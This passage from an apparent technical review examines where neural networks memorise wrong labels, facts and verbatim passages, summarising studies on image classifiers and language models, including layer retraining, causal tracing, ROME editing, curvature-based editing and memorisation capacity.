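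It can also explain why label noise increases the distance. One change to the weights can fit 100 images that share a feature, but if the images have nothing in common, the network needs 100 separate changes. If these changes are equally long and at right angles to each other, the total distance is ten times the length of one change. But the calculation assumes that the network can fit its data, so it does not explain why distance rises with width in networks too small to do so.

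Neural tangent kernel theory treats the hidden representations of an infinitely wide network as fixed during training. Such a network could memorise its labels without any visible change in its hidden layers. Real networks are usually far from the infinite-width limit, and Zhang and colleagues point out that some of the proofs require a width that grows as a power of the number of training examples. They also saw weights that moved little, but in their more ordinary networks the layers behaved differently from one another. A theory that treats the network as a uniform whole does not explain those differences.

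### What layers learn from purely random labels

When all the labels are random, any useful structure that a layer learns must come from the images themselves, because the labels contain no information about them. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) that the first layer does learn such structure.

Maennel and colleagues assumed normally distributed inputs and starting weights with no preferred direction. Under these assumptions, the first layer's weights, on average over training runs, share the principal components of the inputs. Principal components are uncorrelated directions of variation in the data, ranked by how much the data vary along them. In small patches of photographs, for example, the largest component is usually overall brightness.

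The proof uses symmetry. Mirroring all the inputs along one component leaves their distribution unchanged, and the random labels and starting weights are not biased toward either side. Training is therefore as likely to produce a given set of weights as its mirror image. Any correlation between the weights along two different components changes sign in the mirror image, so its average is zero. This holds whatever the learning rate or the design of the later layers.

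Maennel and colleagues tested whether this structure is useful by training VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 other images with either true or random labels. With some settings, the network learnt both kinds of new labels faster than an untrained one. They had scaled the weights back to their original size between the two stages, so larger weights can't explain the gain. In a small convolutional network, they got almost the same gain by drawing new random first-layer weights with the learned principal components.

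They then built the weights of up to three convolutional layers from the principal components of each layer's inputs, without using labels. After 100 steps of training on true labels, test accuracy was 31% with ordinary random weights, 33% with one layer built this way, 37% with two and 40% with three. So even a layer some way into the network can benefit from the statistics of its inputs alone.

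With other settings, training on random labels first made later learning slower. Many ReLU units, especially in the later layers, stopped responding to most images soon after the switch to the new task, which left the network with less usable capacity. Wider layers reduced the problem. Maennel and colleagues conclude that early layers generalise while later layers specialise, even when the labels are random. However, inactive units show that a layer has become less adaptable, which doesn't necessarily mean that it stores the old labels.

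### Random labels with altered copies of the images

Maennel and colleagues avoided data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of each image, because the network learns from the copies which changes to ignore. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* examines what happens with augmentation. Each network had a ResNet or VGG encoder followed by a projector, a small fully connected network with one hidden layer. The augmentations were random cropping, flipping and recolouring, plus blending pairs of images along with their labels.

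All the trained networks fitted their labels perfectly on the unaltered images. The researchers then tested the encoder's output with a nearest-neighbour probe that used the true labels:

| Network and data | Before training | Random labels | Random labels and altered copies | True labels and altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 91.3% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 89.0% |
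| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% |

When trained with altered copies, the encoder learnt a good deal about the true classes, even though the random labels contained no information about them. Probes could recover the random labels only from the projector, where the true classes became much harder to recover. A theory in which representations stay fixed can't explain this, because the encoder's representations improved.

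The proposed explanation is that a network without the capacity to memorise every copy of an image separately has to find what the copies have in common. In one test, the researchers made a fixed number of copies of each image and gave every copy its own random label. The copies became harder to fit as their number grew, until ResNet-18 could no longer fit them within about a million training steps. When all copies of an image had the same random label, the probe's accuracy rose with the number of copies and then levelled off.

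Images need to share more than a label for this to happen. In one experiment, researchers grouped each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 50 different photographs of the same class and gave each group one random label. Probe accuracy was 12%, compared with 55% when they used altered copies of the 1,000 images instead. Altered copies of a cat photograph all show the same cat. Photographs of different cats have little in common except being cats, which is not enough to determine their label because other groups of cats have other labels.

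The clearest reason for memorising late is that earlier layers can reduce the number of distinct inputs to memorise. Suppose each of 50,000 images has 100 copies. A layer that receives the copies as quite different inputs would have to memorise random labels for five million examples. If earlier layers first make the copies of each image nearly identical, later layers have only 50,000 to memorise.

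The encoder was convolutional and the projector fully connected, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of layer type. Convolutions make it easier to ignore small shifts in an image, so the different roles of the encoder and projector may partly reflect the design. The encoder also has to keep different cats distinguishable, or the projector could not give them different labels. The mechanism depends on the copies, so it gives no reason to expect late memorisation in networks trained without them.

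### Why memorised directions have little weight in an average

Bernstein and colleagues give a different account of how general and memorised content separate, based on the Fisher information. For a whole training set of *n* examples, this is the average of the matrices for the individual examples:

*F* = (*F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*ₙ) / *n*

Fisher projection relies on this averaging, which works better with larger training sets. A direction that affects every example with a sensitivity of 2 has an eigenvalue of 2 at any training set size, but one that affects only a single example just as strongly has an eigenvalue of 0.002 with 1,000 examples and 0.00004 with 50,000.

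The argument assumes that different memorised examples use nearly perpendicular directions. Bernstein and colleagues tested how many examples contribute to each direction with the participation ratio. If *c*ᵢ is the contribution of example *i*, the ratio is

(sum of *c*ᵢ)² / (*n* × sum of *c*ᵢ²)

The ratio equals 1 if all examples contribute equally and 1/*n* if only one does. In the first layer of the network that had memorised 500 noise images, it fell only about tenfold from the largest eigenvalues to the smallest. If the directions had ranged from ones shared by all 50,500 training images to ones used by a single image, it would have fallen about 50,000-fold. So memorised examples seem to share directions to a considerable extent, at least in that layer.

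Averaging works the same way in every layer, so it does not predict where memorisation occurs either. The differences between layers in the projection experiments must come from something else, such as how similar the network's representations of the noise images still are at each layer.

### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues built a linear "barcode" model to show the mechanism in a case they could solve exactly. Each input has *r* informative features, which determine the correct label, and *d* barcode features, which are random numbers unrelated to it. The label is a list of *r* positive or negative numbers, and label noise flips some of their signs in the training data. Linear regression fits the noisy labels using both kinds of feature.

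With unlimited data, the regression would give the barcode features no weight. In a finite training set, some of them happen to match the flipped signs, and the regression uses these coincidences to fit the noise. Setting the barcode weights to zero after training lowers the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled examples by

*V* × *d* / (*n* − *r* − *d* − 1)

where *V* is the variance of the label noise. Take a single informative feature, labels of +1 or −1 and a 10% chance of a flip, which gives *V* = 0.36. With 1,002 training examples and 100 barcode features, removing the barcode lowers the error by 0.36 × 100/900 = 0.04. With 500 barcode features the improvement is 0.36, and with 100 features but 10,002 examples it is less than 0.004.

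The formula applies only when there are more examples than features, so the regression can't fit every label. The improvement grows without limit as the number of features approaches the number of examples, where double descent peaks. The image classifiers in the projection experiments had fitted all their labels, which puts them outside this range if all their weights are counted. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the condition limits only the number of barcode features in a local model, not the total number of weights in a larger network.

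Removing directions can also do harm, because a weak informative feature varies so little that its direction becomes mixed with the barcode directions, and a projection then removes both. When few labels are wrong, keeping every direction works best. With more label noise, keeping an intermediate number gives the lowest error. The model has only one layer of weights, so it can reproduce the separation of rule and noise but not how that separation depends on depth.

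### Starting weights as a prior

Wang and Yang's PAC-Bayes reading starts from distance. Chatterji and colleagues had already derived a bound of this kind with a separate term for each layer. The prior is a normal distribution centred on the starting weights. As in module criticality, each layer then goes only a fraction α of the way to its trained weights, with added noise of standard deviation σ. For the resulting network, test error exceeds training error by at most about

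√(*S* / 4*m*), where *S* is the sum over all layers of *k* × log(1 + α² × distance² / (*k*σ²))

This leaves out some smaller terms. Here *k* is the number of weights in a layer and *m* is the number of training examples. Suppose a layer has a million weights, has moved a distance of 10, needs its fully trained weights (α = 1) and tolerates noise of 0.1. Its term in the sum is about 9,950, which alone would allow a gap of 22 percentage points with 50,000 training examples. If the network worked equally well with the layer reset to its starting weights (α = 0), the term would be zero, however far the layer had moved.

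The bound connects ambient layers with generalisation, but nothing in it depends on a layer's position. The values of α and σ that each layer tolerates must be found by experiment, and there is still no explanation for why deeper layers often tolerate being reset to their starting weights. The bound only limits how large the generalisation gap can be, so a layer with a large term may still have learnt something useful.

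To apply the bound to the original network, Chatterji and colleagues rely on their conjecture that moving weights back towards their starting values does not reduce test error. In their ResNet-18, test error rose steadily as they moved the weights of one layer, or of all layers, towards the start. But when Stephenson and colleagues rewound the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 to an earlier epoch, test accuracy improved. This makes the conjecture doubtful for networks that have memorised many wrong labels, but does not disprove it, because weights from an earlier epoch need not lie on the straight line between the starting and final weights.

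### Rules and facts in the same weights

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a theory that treats memorisation as part of the task. Each training example has a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε the label follows a linear rule, and with probability ε it is random and counts as a "fact". The model must apply the rule to new examples and also recall the facts it was trained on.

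A purely linear model can't do both well. Farné and colleagues therefore analysed very wide networks with a fixed random first layer, in which only the output weights learn. In their theory, the activation function matters only through the strength of its linear part, μ₁, which helps to learn the rule, and the strength of its non-linear part, μ⋆, which makes memorisation possible. For a squared-error loss, the best ratio is

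μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This ratio is 1.03 if 10% of the examples are facts and 0.44 if half are. At this ratio, the network recalls every fact and has the lowest error on the rule that this method can reach. If the non-linear part is weaker, the network can learn the rule just as well, but only with regularisation that makes it forget some facts. If it is stronger, the network recalls all the facts but applies the rule less accurately.

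In this model, a single layer of output weights stores both the rule and the facts, so a network does not need separate layers for them. Only that layer learns, so the theory gives no prediction about depth. It does suggest a limit on what a network with fixed early layers can achieve. With a squared-error loss, the error on the rule falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per input dimension, while the error of the best possible predictor falls faster, in inverse proportion to the number itself. It is not known whether a network with a trained first layer could match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

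Farné and colleagues also compared trained convolutional networks with two and four layers, and about the same number of weights, on cats, dogs and 1,228 randomly labelled cars. They froze every layer below the output and refitted the output weights with different amounts of regularisation. When the lower layers had random, untrained features, the output weights that worked best on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce the labels of many cars. With the trained two-layer network they failed on fewer cars, and with the four-layer network they reproduced every car's label.

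The deeper network made both the rule and the facts easy to read from its last representation. Farné and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show that depth alone was responsible, or explain how training produced this representation. They also leave open whether memorised content is stored in particular parts of larger networks, such as the attention or fully connected layers of a transformer.

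## Where do language models memorise labels, facts and passages?

Language models can learn wrong labels, as image classifiers can, along with facts and sometimes whole passages of text. Researchers have reported finding this content in different parts of transformers, from the first layers to the last.

### Wrong labels in twelve classification tasks

Dankers and Titov extended the image experiments to text. They fine-tuned four 12-layer language models (BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m) separately on 12 classification tasks. Five tasks tested language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The rest covered sentiment, hate speech or topics. In every task, 15% of the training examples had a wrong label, and the models trained for 50 epochs, long enough to fit nearly all the labels.

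Dankers and Titov then used four methods to find the layers responsible:

- Layer retraining works as in Maini and colleagues' experiment, except that the reset layers return to their weights from before fine-tuning.
- Layer swapping replaces some layers with those of a second model, fine-tuned on the true labels with the same random seed.
- The gradient method calculates how strongly each layer's weights would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels.
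- Probing trains a classifier to tell mislabelled from correctly labelled examples by their representations. A layer scores highly if the classifier does better on it than on the layer before.

The score for retraining and swapping is the memorisation error, the share of mislabelled examples that no longer get their wrong label. Dankers and Titov changed between one and 12 neighbouring layers at a time and scaled the scores so that changing all 12 counted as 100%. On average, the swapped models misclassified only 0.3% of the correctly labelled examples, so general damage does not explain why swapping made models lose the wrong labels.

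### A test with a known answer

Dankers and Titov checked the four methods on models where they knew which layers could learn the wrong labels. They trained each model on two tasks at once. One task could change every layer, while the task with the wrong labels could change only two (layers 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12). A method passed if the layer it ranked first was one of those two, and a random guess would pass one time in six.

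Swapping was as reliable as retraining, and almost all its first choices were correct. Probes did about as poorly as gradients, at a little over 60%, and in Pythia the gradients were barely better than guessing. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that the test suits swapping and retraining particularly well, because it confines the wrong labels to whole layers and these two methods replace whole layers. Both methods may do worse when memorisation involves many layers at once.

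The result also gives some reason to distrust the probes used on image classifiers. But those probes tested for the memorised label itself rather than for signs that a label was wrong, so their error rate could be quite different.

### A gradual shift across the layers

In ordinary fine-tuned models, changing one layer rarely undid the memorisation. For most combinations of model and task, even the most influential layer accounted for less than 15% of the wrong labels. Dankers and Titov looked more closely at two tasks in OPT, judging whether one sentence follows from another and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Reversing the memorisation completely required changing 7 to 10 neighbouring layers. In these two cases, the wrong labels were not held jointly by the last few layers, a possibility Maini and colleagues had left open because they changed only one layer at a time.

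Early layers mattered more than deeper ones overall. Dankers and Titov summarised each task by an average depth, weighting every layer by its memorisation error. If all 12 layers mattered equally, the average would be 6.5. Most averages were a little below that, and the language-understanding tasks had the lowest. The order of the tasks was similar across the four models, with an average rank correlation of 0.85.

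To see why early layers mattered, Dankers and Titov drew a line through the average representations of pairs of classes in each layer and tracked where the mislabelled examples fell along it. These examples began drifting from their true class towards their assigned class in the first layers and kept moving through the network. Replacing the bottom six layers with those of the clean model stopped the drift in every task. Replacing the top six stopped it in only a few, because many examples had already moved too far by then. This gradual drift is very different from the abrupt late change that Stephenson and colleagues saw in VGG-16.

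Deeper layers were more important in tasks where the model generalised well. Across all models and tasks, held-out performance had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the layer at which mislabelled examples crossed over to their assigned class. This may be because a model that has learnt a strong pattern groups examples by true class in its early layers, so later layers have to move the mislabelled ones to their assigned class. If the model has learnt only a weak pattern, there would be little early grouping to override.

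Early layers may not matter most in larger models. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the middle layers mattered most and the lowest ones much less, although the order of the tasks was similar. All these results concern labels learnt during fine-tuning, when the weights already encoded a great deal about language.

### The search for facts

Studies of factual knowledge usually break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris", "is located in" and "France". In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find out where a model retrieves the object. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the procedure with the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle:

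1. Give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save all its representations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the representation of the tower's name at the input. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the saved representations at one position in the text and in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those representations carry.

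On average, the effect was largest in the fully connected parts of early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues based an editing method, ROME, on this result. ROME treats a fully connected layer as a lookup table in which the subject is the key and information about it is the value. It changes the value for one key by adding one simple pattern to a weight matrix. For example, an edit can make the model place a university in Sweden instead of Spain. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

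Dankers and Titov's review lists more evidence that language models memorise in early layers. In 2023, Geva and colleagues blocked parts of the computation in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and concluded that the lower fully connected layers store factual information. In the same year, Haviv and colleagues found that early layers of BERT and GPT-2 retrieve facts and idioms, and that deeper layers then increase the probability the model assigns to the answer.

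Dai and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2022. They searched BERT for "knowledge neurons", whose activity affects whether the model expresses a particular fact, and found them mostly in the top layers. They also updated facts by changing these neurons. The conflicting studies used different methods and partly different models, but Haviv and colleagues' result suggests a way to reconcile them. If deeper layers strengthen an answer that earlier layers have retrieved, changing neurons near the output can alter the answer even though the fact is stored in earlier layers.

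### Editing a fact where it is not stored

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

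An edit that raises the false answer from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90.

In the tracing results, many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet the average score for edit success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace there.

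The first of these comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all edits outside the last layer succeeded, so most of the 94.7% must come from the difference between that layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

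Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so a strong edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that the edited layer held the fact. Causal tracing, like a probe, shows where a fact appears in the representations, which may not be where the weights store it.

Dankers and Titov warn that a local edit can change a model's output without erasing what the model memorised. Leaving the memorised content in place may be harmless for a fact about a city but is more worrying for personal information.

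### Passages in a small model

Memorising a passage word for word is easier to define than memorising a fact. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-Neo 125M the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of the paragraphs.

Stoehr and colleagues compared the model's gradients for memorised paragraphs with those for paragraphs it had not memorised. Memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicted them well, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers. One attention head in the second block stood out, and it attended mainly to the rarest words in the opening, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe". Its attention to a word had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the word was. In one paragraph,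 replacing the single word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens. The researchers speculate that the model uses a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest.

If so, the head identifies the passage, and the words that follow may be stored elsewhere. Gradients also did poorly in Dankers and Titov's control test, and when Stoehr and colleagues replaced activations instead, they found different components. Stoehr and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from fine-tuning the model to forget. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients made it forget more of the memorised paragraphs than changing all the weights, with less harm to other text. Changing a random 0.1% had no such effect. The chosen weights are clearly effective for forgetting, but given Hase and colleagues' results, that does not establish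 where the paragraphs are stored.

### Passages in larger models

Two studies of the Pythia models, which were released with their training data, disagree about which layers are involved in memorisation. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied versions with 2.8 to 12 billion weights. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise memorised passages from the model's attention patterns alone. The patterns fell into two groups. Passages that the model can "guess" because their opening makes the rest largely predictable, such as numbered lists, involved attention in the lower layers. Passages that the model had to "recall" involved attention between neighbouring words in the upper layers.

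This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the lower-layer attention head identified by Stoehr and colleagues mainly helps with guessing. They also cite work by Menta and colleagues, who reduced verbatim recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers, with little loss of general performance. But attention patterns show only how a model moves information between words, not what the fully connected layers store.

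Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights through training. Like Loss Change Allocation, their method divides changes in loss among the weights, but it also divides them among the training texts. The effect of one text on the loss for a passage is

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage's loss × size of the weight change × alignment)

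Alignment is a cosine. It is positive if the weight change is in a direction that lowers the loss on the passage, and negative if the direction raises the loss.

In the 1-billion-weight model, training on a passage lowered the loss on that passage most efficiently when the model ended up memorising it. The alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for rarer memorised ones and about 0.18 for the rest. Training on other texts tended to undo the memorisation of the frequent passages, so these had to be repeated to stay memorised. Training on other texts had almost no effect on the rarer memorised passages.

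The lower layers were the most involved in both learning and forgetting. Changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in these layers, removed the memorised passages from the final model. Memorisation also began early. After only 256 training steps, the loss on frequent passages fell below the loss on similar, unmemorised text, and the model did much of its memorising while it was still learning basic grammar, whereas image classifiers trained on wrong labels learn the general pattern first.

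Eichin and colleagues left out code and passages with repeated sequences, which removed many of the passages a model could guess. The lower layers were still the most important, so guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two studies may have measured different stages, since Eichin and colleagues looked at weight changes during training and the other study looked at attention during recitation. Eichin and colleagues also had only 32 passages in each group, and they simulated the weight changes at saved points in training instead of recording the real ones.

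Starting to recite a memorised passage and continuing it may also depend on different parts of a model. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched for circuits, the smallest sets of connected components that can perform a given function. The circuits that start a recitation could also continue it, but those that only continue it could not start one.

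### Removing directions of low curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited parts of layers instead of whole layers. Bernstein and colleagues later used Fisher projections based on this method. Both methods keep only the weight directions to which the model is most sensitive on average.

In a large model, the exact calculation is impossible. A matrix of 4,000 by 11,000 has 44 million weights, so its Fisher information would have almost 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. Merullo and colleagues approximated it with two much smaller matrices, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. If these have eigenvalues μⱼ and λᵢ, each pair of their eigenvectors defines one direction in the weights, with

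curvature of direction (*i*, *j*) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

They kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. They did this to the fully connected parts of layers 23, 24 and 25 in OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training data.

| Test | What it requires | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages | Exact recitation | 99.9% | 3.4% |
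| Historical quotations | Exact recitation | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| PopQA | Facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| TriviaQA | Facts from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with an article | Facts from a supplied text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation and damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, but mostly spared logic and reading. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model reasoned correctly until the final sum, where it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorised sums or calculates them using precise mechanisms that few other tasks use.

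The loss of facts conflicts with the conclusion Gromov and colleagues drew from removing deeper layers, that knowledge is probably stored in the early ones. The type of test may partly explain the difference. The edited model lost only three percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test that Gromov and colleagues mainly used.

Merullo and colleagues also edited a 12-block vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong. Editing the first and last blocks together worked best. The model then gave 3.5% of the mislabelled images their wrong training label, down from 81.6%, and gave 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

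For both models, Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and kept the one that worked best. This identifies good layers to edit, which may not be where the content is stored. They do not claim to have erased the content, since further training can bring suppressed memories back.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the total amount a model can memorise. They trained small GPT-style transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore contains 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits, with no pattern that helps to predict them. As the number of training sequences increased, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at its capacity.

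Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. If the 3.6-bit figure also holds for large models, one with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. The paper mentions a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much.

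The figure is an average over the whole model. Multiplying it by the number of weights in a layer does not show how much that layer has memorised, because some layers may use far more of their capacity than others. The experiments show that memorising needs little depth, since models with a single transformer block stored 2.9 to 3.9 bits per weight and models with eight blocks stored 2.9 to 3.7.

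Other experiments give figures lower than 3.6 bits per weight. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits of knowledge per weight using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers that memorised random labels. A model's capacity therefore depends on what it has to store and how it is trained.

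With real text, it is harder to separate memorisation from general knowledge. Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that has learnt from much more text. Their measure of unintended memorisation is

bits needed to encode a text with the reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

Suppose a sentence takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model but only 50 with the model under test. The model under test has then memorised 150 bits about that sentence. If the reference model also takes only 50 bits, the memorised amount is zero, and whatever the tested model has learnt about the sentence counts as generalisation.

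### Why a fact is not like a wrong label

By this measure, knowing the capital of France counts mostly as generalisation, because any good reference model knows it too. But a model can't work out from a general rule that the capital is Paris. It has to store the name, just as it has to store a wrong label, though the name, unlike the wrong label, also helps it with new examples.

Unlike a wrong label, which helps a model with only one training example, a fact helps with every sentence that depends on it. *FictionalQA* (2025), which studies how models learn facts from invented documents, notes that models very often learn a fact without memorising, word for word, any document that contains it. Such a fact would not count as memorised in the sense used for image classifiers, because it carries over to other text.

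Removing memorised wrong labels should not raise a model's loss on new data, whereas removing memorised facts should raise it on any text that mentions them. Merullo and colleagues' results fit this. Removing low-curvature directions made their vision transformer more accurate on new images, but it raised their language model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on new text from 19.0 to 22.8.

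In Merullo and colleagues' tests, the edit hardly affected accuracy on common types of fact, such as the largest city in a country, but it reduced accuracy on rare ones, such as the chief executive of a company, by as much as 78%. A fact that appears in a single document is close to a memorised example, since little else in the training data depends on it. Such a fact can still be true and useful. Feldman and Zhang similarly found rare but genuine photographs among their most strongly memorised examples.

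Passages vary in the same way. The edited model could still continue the widely quoted preamble to the US Constitution, but it could no longer continue the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. A leaked telephone number is much more like a wrong label, because being able to reproduce it helps the model predict almost no other text.
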